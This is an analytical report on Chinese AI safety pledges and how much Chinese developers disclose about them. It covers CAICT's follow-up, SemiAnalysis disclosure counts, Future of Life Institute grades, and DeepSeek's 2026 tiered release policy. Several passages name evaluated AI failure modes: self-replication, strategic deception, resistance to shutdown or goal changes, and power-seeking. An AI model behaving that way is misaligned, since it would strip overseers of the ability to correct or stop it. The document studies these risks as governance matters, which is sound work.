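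The new signatories were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them is among the nine main developers, so they added little to the pledge's coverage of frontier models.

### How CAICT followed up

CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge, including how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used in safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation, despite the lack of binding enforcement.

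By July 2025, CAICT and the AIIA had published short summaries of 43 common practices on a website. Concordia AI found them "relatively generic", with little insight into what individual companies did. The reader who disputed DeepSeek's absence cited the same website as proof that DeepSeek and others had disclosed how they kept their promises. The companies did report something within seven months of signing, but outsiders can't tell from a list of common practices which company tested which model, or whether any signatory had fallen short.

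Alongside the revised text, CAICT promised to use "disclosure actions" and "testing and verification" to implement the commitments. It has since run tests that could serve this purpose. In November 2025 it published an evaluation of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, all signatories, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The tests covered faulty code and help with cyberattacks. Three months later CAICT added a frontier safety section to its benchmark, with tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

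This improves what CAICT can measure, but it had not yet provided a way to check whether companies were keeping the pledge. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT has historically left out model names when it publishes benchmark results. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and the newsletter said it was unclear when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks.

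Meanwhile, the organisers turned to new pledges on AI agents. Thirteen companies signed AIIA commitments on agent safety in February 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that in November, CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, released a self-discipline convention on agents. The convention's eight measures include security defences and internal oversight, but also connecting different companies' agents and speeding up their use in industry. As reported, none of the eight is a test for dangerous capabilities.

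### How an earlier pledge preceded regulation

A voluntary pledge may influence companies more in China than it would elsewhere, because a ministry backs the organisers. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge. Singer wrote that these recommendations became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that remember this have a reason to take a new pledge seriously, since preparing early usually costs less than rebuilding a product after a rule takes effect. Officials can also use the pledge to learn what companies can manage before anyone drafts a rule.

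Wei Kai of CAICT presented the AIIA's annual report in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. The following month he became a vice-chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety. If that group wanted to turn the pledge's red-teaming commitment into a technical standard, Wei would already know what signatories had reported.

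However, the precedent is a single case, and Singer did not count the industry pledges that led to nothing. It also led to rules on online content, which the CAC already wanted to control, rather than rules on catastrophic risk. Still, there is reason for patience, because the rules on recommendation algorithms date from 2022, two to three years after the AIIA's work. At that pace, rules based on the December 2024 pledge might not appear until 2027.

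Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Western companies have also backed away from their promises. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. These companies or their parents had all signed the Seoul text. A ministry could in principle make such a retreat harder for a Chinese company. But the reviewers could see the Western retreat because the companies had made specific public promises, whereas a Chinese signatory could lower its "realistic" baselines without outsiders noticing.

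### Why the results may stay private

Ministry backing gives companies a reason to satisfy the ministry, which they can do in private. They can send CAICT a description of their safety team, let it test their models, and receive a score that it never publishes under their name. This might make a model safer if CAICT found a serious weakness and the developer fixed it, but neither the public nor foreign governments would know.

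Chinese developers still rarely publish safety results for their releases, despite the pledge. China Economic Review reported that SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers through mid-September 2026. Seven of the nine had signed the pledge.

MIIT also has other priorities. At the AIIA's meeting in February 2026, the ministry's Gan Xiaobin listed four. The first three were chips and industrial models, wider use of AI, and international cooperation, and the last included stronger industry self-regulation. He presented manufacturing as the main area for AI. An official with these goals might hesitate to publish a finding that a leading Chinese model could help attackers, especially while its developer was looking for customers abroad.

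In its November 2025 report, CAICT gave loss of human control medium-to-low priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It also observed that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks. Signatories that follow CAICT's priorities would therefore probably test whether a model helps with cyberattacks well before testing whether it resists shutdown.

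Developers have reasons to do only the safety work required of them. People in the industry told Graylin in July 2026 that companies found the existing rules burdensome. Several argued that American chip restrictions added to the problem because a company short of computing power is more likely to skimp on safety. They wanted the restrictions lifted, so they had a motive to say this, but large evaluations do take computing power that a company could use for training or serving customers.

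CAICT could change these incentives without a new law. It has a list of signatories and a benchmark that includes frontier risks, and it has publicly promised to use disclosure and testing. If it published the results and named the models, companies would have to explain poor scores to customers and could advertise good ones.

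## What Chinese developers have tested and what they have published

CAICT usually withholds the names of the models it tests, so outsiders depend heavily on what developers publish about their own models. In the broadest count of those publications, SemiAnalysis matched safety results to 31 of 857 releases (3.6%) by the nine main developers from 2021 to 15 September 2026. Only nine releases (1.1%) had results at or before launch, China Economic Review reported.

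### How SemiAnalysis counted

A result counted only if it was specific and belonged to an identifiable version of a model, according to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian summary of the study. It could concern harmful answers, ways around a model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. This rule excludes general assurances that a company takes safety seriously, as well as results for a family of models when the version tested is unclear. The rule is strict but sensible, because two versions of one model can behave quite differently.

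Put together, the figures in the two accounts divide the releases like this:

| | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Result, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| Neither a matched result nor "no disclosure" | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Neither account explains the groups of six and 13. The 13 may be cases in which a company published something about safety that SemiAnalysis couldn't match to a version.

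The median delay for the 16 late results was 42 days, and the longest was 349. A late result can still warn users, but it can't affect the decision to release the model. It may also describe a model that people are about to replace. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports that Z.ai released models in June and August 2026. At that pace, a user who waited 42 days for a safety result might have only a few weeks left before the next model.

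### Small models and missing dates

The 857 releases average about 95 per developer, or roughly 17 per developer a year. No company builds 17 frontier models a year, so the total must include many small or specialised models and variants of the same model. For example, if a company releases a model in six sizes, each in a raw version and a chat version, that counts as 12 releases. If it publishes test results for only the largest chat model, it has covered the version most people would worry about, but its disclosure rate is one in 12.

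The rate therefore depends heavily on which models are counted in the total. If each of the nine developers had released ten flagship models, and all 31 results were for those models, the rate would be 34% instead of 3.6%.

The figures for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, suggest that the low figure is closer to the truth. SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93% of these releases. SecurityLab called this the most noticeable gap, though it is slightly smaller than the 94.9% for the whole sample. Reasoning models are more capable on average, so if developers mostly published results for their strongest models, well over 7% of these releases should have published results. The check is imperfect because reasoning models also come in small versions.

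A single total for almost six years also can't show whether disclosure changed after the 2024 Declaration, the industry pledge of December 2024 or the 2025 Action Plan. Press accounts of the study give no breakdown by year or by company. If 300 of the releases came after the Action Plan and accounted for all 31 results, disclosure would have risen from nothing to about 10%. The totals would be the same if the results were spread evenly across the releases and the disclosure rate had not changed.

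The sample also starts in 2021, before ChatGPT, when developers in any country rarely published tests for dangerous capabilities. Including those early years lowers the overall rate but reveals little about current practice. The count is good evidence that Chinese developers have published very little, but it shows almost nothing about whether China's position abroad made them publish more.

### Three documents on cyber or biological capabilities

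Even the 3.6% figure overstates how much developers have published about catastrophic risk, because a refusal rate counts as a safety result. SecurityLab reported that only four of the nine sets of results available by launch described behavioural safety, meaning how a model responds to users. Only three documents included tests of cyberattack or biological capabilities. If each document covered one release, that would be 0.35% of the sample.

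Z.ai came closest to a proper evaluation of this kind with GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. The company said the model had become better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities and needed safety testing before its weights were released, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai delayed the weights for that reason. It thus publicly tied a model's release to a dangerous capability, which neither the Action Plan nor the industry pledge specifically required.

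However, Z.ai also used the model's cyber skills to promote it. Semafor reported that the company said GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark. Security firms want models that find flaws before criminals do, so a high score attracts customers as well as worrying regulators. Few legitimate customers would choose a general chatbot for its ability to explain how to grow a pathogen. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to publish cyber results that doesn't apply to biological ones, so GLM-5.3 is only weak evidence that they will publish biological results too.

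### Safety grades

Outside organisations have also graded a few Chinese companies on more than their published test results. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, three of them Chinese. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, then graded the companies using 37 indicators in six areas.

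Z.ai and Alibaba's cloud division each received an overall D-, and DeepSeek received an F. All three received an F in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside evaluators. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess.

Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. The American company xAI also failed, and the French company Mistral came last, below DeepSeek. No company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps real people with a dangerous task. So some Western companies are also silent about catastrophic risk, though the three leading American companies had published far more than any of the Chinese ones.

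Unlike the SemiAnalysis total, the grades can be compared over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), published in the same month as the Action Plan, gave failing grades to both Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek. By the end of the year both had a D, but in July 2026 Z.ai fell to a D- and DeepSeek to an F. Alibaba had a D- both times. If the Action Plan had led to a steady rise in disclosure, the grades would probably have kept improving. The comparison is rough because the panel changed slightly and each grade averages expert opinions.

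Some of the credit Chinese companies received in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) was for practices that China's binding rules require, such as labelling AI-made content and reporting incidents. Reviewers thought these rules gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western companies had on some indicators. But neither practice requires testing for dangerous capabilities.

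The institute acknowledged that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. Z.ai answered its survey in 2026, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A low grade may therefore partly reflect a company's unwillingness to deal with an American organisation. The institute also stopped collecting evidence before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and before DeepSeek published its risk policy.

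### Other measures of openness

A developer's general transparency is a poor guide to how much it discloses about safety. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scored DeepSeek's transparency item by item in December 2025, including on the origin of its training data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's admission that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's base model might therefore have learned from OpenAI's indirectly, though the company denied deliberately adding such material in the last phase of pre-training. The scorers still found gaps in DeepSeek's account of where the data came from.

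Publishing this was awkward for a competitor of OpenAI. DeepSeek is evidently willing to discuss embarrassing technical details, so general secrecy doesn't explain why it published so little about dangerous capabilities.

Outsiders can measure some aspects of a model's safety without the developer's help. On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes four public evaluations in the index and a fifth that the firm built to test whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. A company could score well on this index without publishing any safety results of its own.

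Chinese organisations also publish benchmarks, but they do not always keep publishing them. The ChinAI newsletter's *Abandoned?* checked on three benchmarks developed by Chinese groups, including SuperCLUE-Safety, which was first published in September 2023. ChinAI later recalled that CAICT's benchmark clearly stood out for its regular updates.

### Who has a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework should make test results easier to interpret, because the company has to decide beforehand which results would be cause for concern. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published one, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not. Z.ai and Alibaba got a little credit for having safety teams, and all four got some for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

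The finding about Z.ai conflicts with the institute's November 2025 statement that the company had published its framework. The later finding is probably more reliable, because Z.ai had answered the survey for that edition and the institute still advised it to publish a full framework. If the later finding is correct, Z.ai was about 16 months past the Seoul deadline by June 2026. The index did not cover the other six main Chinese developers.

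Outside the nine, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has both a framework and published results. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI and applied it in July 2025 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2025), which assessed models in seven risk areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, strategic deception and AI research that escapes human control. For each risk, the laboratory considered where people deploy a model, where the threat comes from, and which capabilities would make the harm possible.

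An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), appeared the following February with more complex cyberattack scenarios. It covered five areas, which did not include biological or chemical risks. This is still the most systematic public testing for catastrophic risk by a Chinese organisation that trains its own models. Because a Chinese laboratory has done this work and published it under its own name, neither technical difficulty nor a blanket official ban can explain why the commercial developers rarely do the same.

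### DeepSeek's unpublished evaluation of 2025

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed a frontier risk evaluation of its models. According to Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, DeepSeek published nothing about the evaluation and the newspaper could not get a comment.

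Second-hand accounts differ on what DeepSeek tested. Chang and Hsiao described an assessment of risks to "public safety and social stability" but gave no details of its scope. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Quietly Tests Safeguards Against AI Self-Replication* is more specific, reporting that the tests focused on cyberattacks and on whether a model could copy itself. "Social stability" could easily include political content. CoinCentral's account fits the phrase "frontier risk" better, but it relies on one anonymous source.

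If the report is right, DeepSeek ran catastrophic-risk tests and disclosed none of the results, so SemiAnalysis's method would not have counted them. Some of the 813 releases without disclosure may therefore have been tested. One leak about one company doesn't show that many were, and outsiders don't know which models DeepSeek tested, how hard it tried to draw out their abilities, or whether the results changed anything.

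Two months before the report, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published findings on the same danger in DeepSeek's models. CoinCentral reported that the laboratory found no Chinese model that had reached a threshold for halting development, but wanted tighter safeguards in DeepSeek's latest systems, particularly against self-replication. Chang and Hsiao identified these systems as versions of V3 and R1. Nobody has reported the date of DeepSeek's evaluation, so DeepSeek may have run it in response to these findings or finished it earlier.

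Readers could thus learn more about self-replication in DeepSeek's models from a competing laboratory than from DeepSeek. Publishing was less risky for the competitor because it wasn't selling those models.

### Why a developer might keep results to itself

Companies in China and the United States may expect opposite reactions when they report the same risk, such as a model's ability to write working attack code. Sarah Sun, who heads the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, told reporters that American companies publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money. In her view, Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because a model that seems risky will struggle to win acceptance from China's regulators and investors.

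This can be true even if Chinese officials care about catastrophic risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned of losing control over it, said that many Chinese regulators are engineers and understand the danger well. A regulator who takes a danger seriously may react more strongly to a company that admits to it.

Politics gave developers another reason to be careful in 2026. In September, after American AI leaders called for slower development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). A Chinese company that published an alarming result that month could have appeared to support the American side. Yet Xi said on his visit to Washington that same month that AI must remain under human control, and TC260 had just written about models that deceive their testers.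 Officials evidently accepted general talk of catastrophic risk but objected to using it as a reason to slow down, and a bad test result on a leading Chinese model would provide such a reason.

Good tests also take time. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. The newsletter argues that Chinese laboratories use the time American ones spend on pre-release testing to raise their benchmark scores. A Chinese model can then look nearly as good as the best American one on the day of its release, even if the American company has a much better model that it hasn't released. Z.ai would lose much of that advantage if it spent three months on testing.

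This estimate is an outsider's inference, and GLM-5.3 partly contradicts it, since Z.ai held back the weights for testing. But delaying only the weights sets a company back less than delaying the whole release, because it can still offer the model through its own website straight away. The hurry is not specific to China either. Interconnects wrote that SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, was probably closer to the Chinese laboratories than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

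Some developers feel trapped by the race. In a September 2026 blog post, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that AI would soon match him at the specialised programming he had spent years mastering. According to Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), he kept working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. Liu was writing about his job, but the same reasoning applies to safety testing. A company that delays a release for testing loses customers, and any dangerous capability may still reach the public through a competitor.

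The government's economic goals also discourage the publication of unfavorable safety findings. The Carnegie Endowment found in June 2025 that China had increasingly treated AI as a key engine of growth since DeepSeek released R1, though it had also begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely. According to SecurityLab, the state aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. No comparable target exists for safety evaluations. Officials who have to report progress on adoption have little to gain from published findings that make hospitals or factories hesitate to use AI.

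Chinese law does not offset these reasons, because it does not require developers to publish results for dangerous capabilities. The comparison with American companies suggests that such requirements matter. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded their frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. xAI had published one even though it failed the index overall. Mistral, a European company, is the exception because it has no framework.

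### How the case for open models raises the cost

If a company has promised open weights and finds a dangerous capability in its model, it can't rely on the controls of a hosted service. It must either release a model it knows is dangerous or withhold it and disappoint the people who expected to download it.

Chinese officials present open models as a benefit to the world, especially to developing countries, and many researchers believe this too. In the same post, Liu wrote that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Someone with this view has a moral reason as well as a commercial one to release weights, because withholding them leaves the strongest systems with a few companies.

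This makes it safer, in a narrow sense, for a developer not to test for dangers. Without test results, it can release its weights without contradicting anything it has published, but once it publishes a serious finding, it has to explain every later release of weights. Z.ai compromised by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which works only if the company can reduce the danger in the meantime.

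A company that publishes a high cyber score could also lose foreign users. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If such limits depended on a model's cyber skills, a developer that advertised those skills might lose access to the customers it was trying to attract. That loss could eventually outweigh the score's marketing value.

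However, some pressures encourage disclosure. In a Bloomberg column published on 1 December, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argued that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor issue. DeepSeek published the summary of its risk policy two days later.

### Reports to regulators instead of the public

A defender of Chinese practice could reply that companies inform the state instead of the public. On this view, a country with strong regulators has less need for voluntary publication, and counts like SemiAnalysis's mostly measure how closely Chinese companies follow an American custom.

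There is some evidence that the state learns things about AI companies that the public doesn't. Developers file documents with the CAC before launch and must report incidents. The police also inspect AI companies. On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security announced that more than 60% of the companies inspected that year had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. More than 200 AI services had failed to follow the national cybersecurity protection scheme (Faisal, 2026, *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*). The bureau did not name any company or give the total number inspected.

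But the reported findings were about data and ordinary cybersecurity, not dangerous capabilities.

CAICT's mostly anonymous results are more relevant because some of its tests covered help with cyberattacks. They are the best evidence that an organisation close to the state knows more about dangerous capabilities than it publishes. But CAICT can test open models without asking anyone, so its results do not show that developers hand over their own test results.

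Two other arrangements would require officials to know more about developers' models. In September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for communicating about incidents involving very advanced AI, according to Lee. Chinese officials could use it only if developers first told them about an incident. Limits on overseas access to the strongest models would require officials to know which models are the most capable. Both are reasons to expect more private reporting, but neither shows that it was already happening.

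The Future of Life Institute's expert panel described complete deference to government guidance on safety as "complete passivity" for a company building highly advanced AI. This is a valid concern in China, because a company that does only what regulators ask will not evaluate biological risks unless they ask it to.

Private reporting would also do little for people outside China. A hospital in Brazil that downloads a Chinese model can't read the developer's file at the CAC, and neither can a foreign government that wants to know whether the model would help a terrorist. Outside scientists couldn't check whether the tests were any good. A regulator might use a private report to stop a dangerous release, which would protect everyone. But if it allowed the release, users abroad would have the weights without any account of the risks.

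## DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 and where its parts came from

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risks" from its models. In it, the company promised foreign users that future models would come with a statement of which risks it had assessed and why it had decided to release the model. By contrast, according to Chang and Hsiao, DeepSeek never released the results of its 2025 risk evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned, came out about a week before the policy summary.

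ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy as China's first frontier risk policy designed for open weights. The policy is detailed enough to give some indication of who influenced it. If China's position abroad had prompted it, DeepSeek might be expected to cite one of the three international documents, or at least to use their terms.

### Four dangers and three questions

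DeepSeek tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means changing people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale through persuasion or deception, Liu Xiaojie reported for the business news outlet Yicai. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model, according to Zhao Pengchao's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* ("DeepSeek Sets a Threshold for Open Source", 2026).

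These are mostly catastrophic risks, though a tester could stretch "harmful manipulation" to cover political content.

In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For example, a model may be able to deceive its users but rarely try. That is less reassuring if the model has open weights, because other people can retrain it.

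The evaluators then combine the test results with a risk model, which is an account of how the harm might come about. They record how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain they are and why, and how much the AI model adds to the risk, by itself and cumulatively. This description comes from the most detailed press account of the policy, Cheng (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek Just Rewrote the Rules! Not Every Model Can Be Open-Sourced").

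### Separate approval for the website and the weights

DeepSeek offers its models through its own website and programming interface, and as weights to download. Each channel needs its own approval, so a model approved for the website is not automatically approved for download.

Before releasing weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters that run on its servers. Cheng lists this test among the extra conditions for stronger models, but Liu Xiaojie and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) report that it applies to every model the company plans to release openly. The broader rule makes more sense, since people who download weak models also get them without the filters.

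If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It can pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to Phoenix Technology, a Chinese news site.

Some safeguards work in both channels, such as filtering the training data and training the model to behave safely. For open weights, DeepSeek also relies on documentation, monitoring of public reports after release, and licences and terms of use that cover each type of harm. The licence is probably the weakest of these, since a criminal can ignore it. DeepSeek also releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews, and the standard text of that licence doesn't restrict how people use the software. To prohibit harmful uses, DeepSeek would need separate terms or a different licence.

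### How the three tiers work

DeepSeek assigns each new model to one of three tiers in each of the four areas. It compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones, which users can reach only through a company's servers.

A model is in L1 if it is weaker than the strongest open model in that area. After the usual safety assessment, DeepSeek may offer it online and publish the weights. A model is in L2 if it matches or beats the strongest open model but is behind the closed frontier. DeepSeek must then carry out a "red-line analysis", which examines how close the model is to a danger the company considers unacceptable. A model is in L3 if it matches or beats the closed frontier. DeepSeek can publish its weights only if the analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has recorded that margin internally.

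Because the tiers are separate, one dangerous skill is not averaged with the others. A model that is mediocre at most tasks might still be the best open model for finding flaws in software, and an overall ranking would not show that.

### A model that is strong only at cyberattacks

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is better at cyber tasks than any open model but worse than the best closed ones. It trails the best open models in the other three areas.

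| Risk area | Compared with the best open model | Compared with the best closed model | Tier | Before DeepSeek releases the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Stronger | Weaker | L2 | Tests without server filters, red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a decision on staged release, committee approval |
| Chemical and biological | Weaker | Weaker | L1 | Usual assessment, including tests without server filters |
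| Harmful manipulation | Weaker | Weaker | L1 | The same |
| Loss of control | Weaker | Weaker | L1 | The same |

DeepSeek can't release only the harmless parts of the model, since one set of weights contains all its capabilities. The cyber result therefore delays the release of all the weights, even though the model is at L1 in three of the four areas.

For the red-line analysis, the evaluators might ask whether someone with little training could use the model to break into a hospital's network. They would also have to prioritize safeguards that still work after release, which could include removing working attack code from the training data but not adding a filter to DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek would then consider a staged release, perhaps giving the weights to security companies first so they could fix the flaws the model finds. Finally, the company's ethics committee would have to explicitly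 approve the release.

Meanwhile, DeepSeek might already offer the model on its website. If the model had also matched the best closed models on cyber tasks, it would be in L3 for that area, and DeepSeek would keep the weights private unless it could show the safety margin.

### A committee drawn from DeepSeek's own staff

The AI science and technology ethics committee oversees the policy and must approve any release of the weights of a model in L2 or L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. The members come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

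Several of these people will have worked on the model or will have to sell it. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of the teams that manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to change a bad test result. But the committee could still read the result and approve the model anyway, and press accounts do not mention a veto for the safety team.

### Judgement instead of fixed limits

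DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, ChinaTechNews reported. Under a fixed limit, a model might fail if it enabled more than one in ten untrained volunteers to complete a certain laboratory procedure, regardless of the company's release plans. Without such a limit, the experts have to decide whether two in ten is too many, possibly after the company has set a launch date.

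Expert judgement has some advantages over a fixed limit on a test score. Developers can train models to do well on a known test, and a limit that seems cautious today may mean little once the test becomes too easy. Experts can also consider evidence that a single score doesn't capture. But outsiders can't check a judgement the way they can check a number, so they would find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek had become less strict from one model to the next.

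### Tiers that rise as rivals improve

A model's tier depends on how it compares with the best open and closed models at the time, so it isn't a direct measure of danger. Suppose the invented model scores 70 on a cyber test on which the best open model scores 60 and the best closed model 90. That puts it in L2. A month later, another company publishes open weights that score 75. If DeepSeek hasn't released its model yet and repeats the comparison, the model moves to L1, though it can do as much damage as before.

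The reasoning is presumably that an attacker would use the model that scores 75. If so, withholding a weaker model protects few people and takes a useful tool away from everyone else.

However, the other company may not have tested its model. One careless release of a strong open model would then raise the level at which DeepSeek's extra checks begin. The best open model might be over a red line, in which case a slightly weaker one could be too. DeepSeek reportedly requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards, so this could go unnoticed. Evaluators might find the problem through the record of each model's cumulative contribution to risk, if they take that record seriously for L1 models.

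The comparison can also make the policy stricter. If DeepSeek has the best open model in some area, any successor that is at least as good will be in L2 or higher in that area. So a leading developer of open models would often face the extra checks, while one that stays a little behind could avoid them.

### What DeepSeek will and won't publish

DeepSeek promises a model card (a document describing the model) with every general-purpose model it releases, and a technical report where appropriate. In these, DeepSeek should state that it assessed the model under the policy and name the risk areas covered. It should summarise the results, including those of outside evaluations, and give the main conclusions and the reasons for the release decision.

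This goes further than the industry pledge that DeepSeek signed in December 2024, which does not list test results among the things to disclose. The summaries would also count under SemiAnalysis's rule if they contain specific results for an identifiable version, but a card that only says the cyber risk was acceptable would not.

But DeepSeek doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis of safety margins for its strongest models. A hospital or foreign regulator could read that an L3 model had a sufficient margin, but not how large the margin was or how DeepSeek had estimated it. ChinaTechNews concluded that organisations subject to rules such as the EU's AI Act might still have to test the downloaded weights themselves.

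A full report on a model's cyber skills could show attackers what to try, so there is a safety reason to withhold some details. DeepSeek could share the full analysis privately with outside evaluators or governments, but press accounts don't mention any promise to do so. Liu Xiaojie doubted more generally whether companies would strictly follow their own rules when safety conflicted with commercial interests.

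### The risk areas match the EU's Code of Practice

DeepSeek's four risk areas most closely match those in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess. The table compares these with DeepSeek's areas and with those that the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested in July 2025 under the first version of its own framework.

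| DeepSeek's policy | EU Code of Practice | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Cyber offence | Cyber offence |
| Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, collusion |

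The headings alone are weak evidence of where the policy came from, because anyone who lists the worst dangers of AI will probably include weapons and cyberattacks. DeepSeek also left out nuclear and radiological risks, which the Code includes.

The definition of loss of control is much better evidence. The Code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is almost exactly DeepSeek's definition. The Code then lists ways this might happen: misalignment (a model whose aims differ from what people intend), self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in its goals, power-seeking, and creating or improving AI without human direction. DeepSeek's list, as Zhao Pengchao reported it, contains all the items that follow misalignment in the Code, in the same order, including "self-reasoning" (自我推理), an unusual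 term in this context.

Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to produce that list independently, so DeepSeek's drafters must have used the Code or a text that shares its wording. The shared list is not a citation, though, and it doesn't show whether they worked from the Code or from a Chinese document that had borrowed from it.

Other terms in the policy also resemble those in the AI Act. At the start of the policy, DeepSeek notes that people speak of both "systemic risks" and "frontier risks", and chooses "systemic risks" for both, according to a notice in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. "Systemic risk" is the legal term in the AI Act. DeepSeek also attributes these risks to its models' "high-impact dual-use capabilities" (高影响力双重用途能力), according to the technology news site IT Home. The AI Act's phrase is "high-impact capabilities", without "dual-use", which means that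 the same capabilities can be used for good or harm.

The procedures are similar too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) sets out the part of the Code on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which refers to evidence from evaluations, risk modelling, risk estimation and monitoring after release. DeepSeek's policy has counterparts to all of these. But the Code also requires "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk. DeepSeek seems to have adopted much of the European method but not these thresholds, which are its easiest requirement to check.

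METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework based mainly on the Code's safety chapter and put it in the public domain (METR, 2025). A developer could copy the whole structure and fill in its own details. Concordia AI is another possible link. The European AI Office selected it in 2026 as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on outside evaluators, so it could have explained the European approach to DeepSeek. There is no public evidence that it did, or that DeepSeek used METR's sample.

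### The red lines have a named Chinese source

ChinaTechNews reported that DeepSeek's policy refers for its red lines to the categories in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published together. That framework is different from TC260's similarly named AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0.

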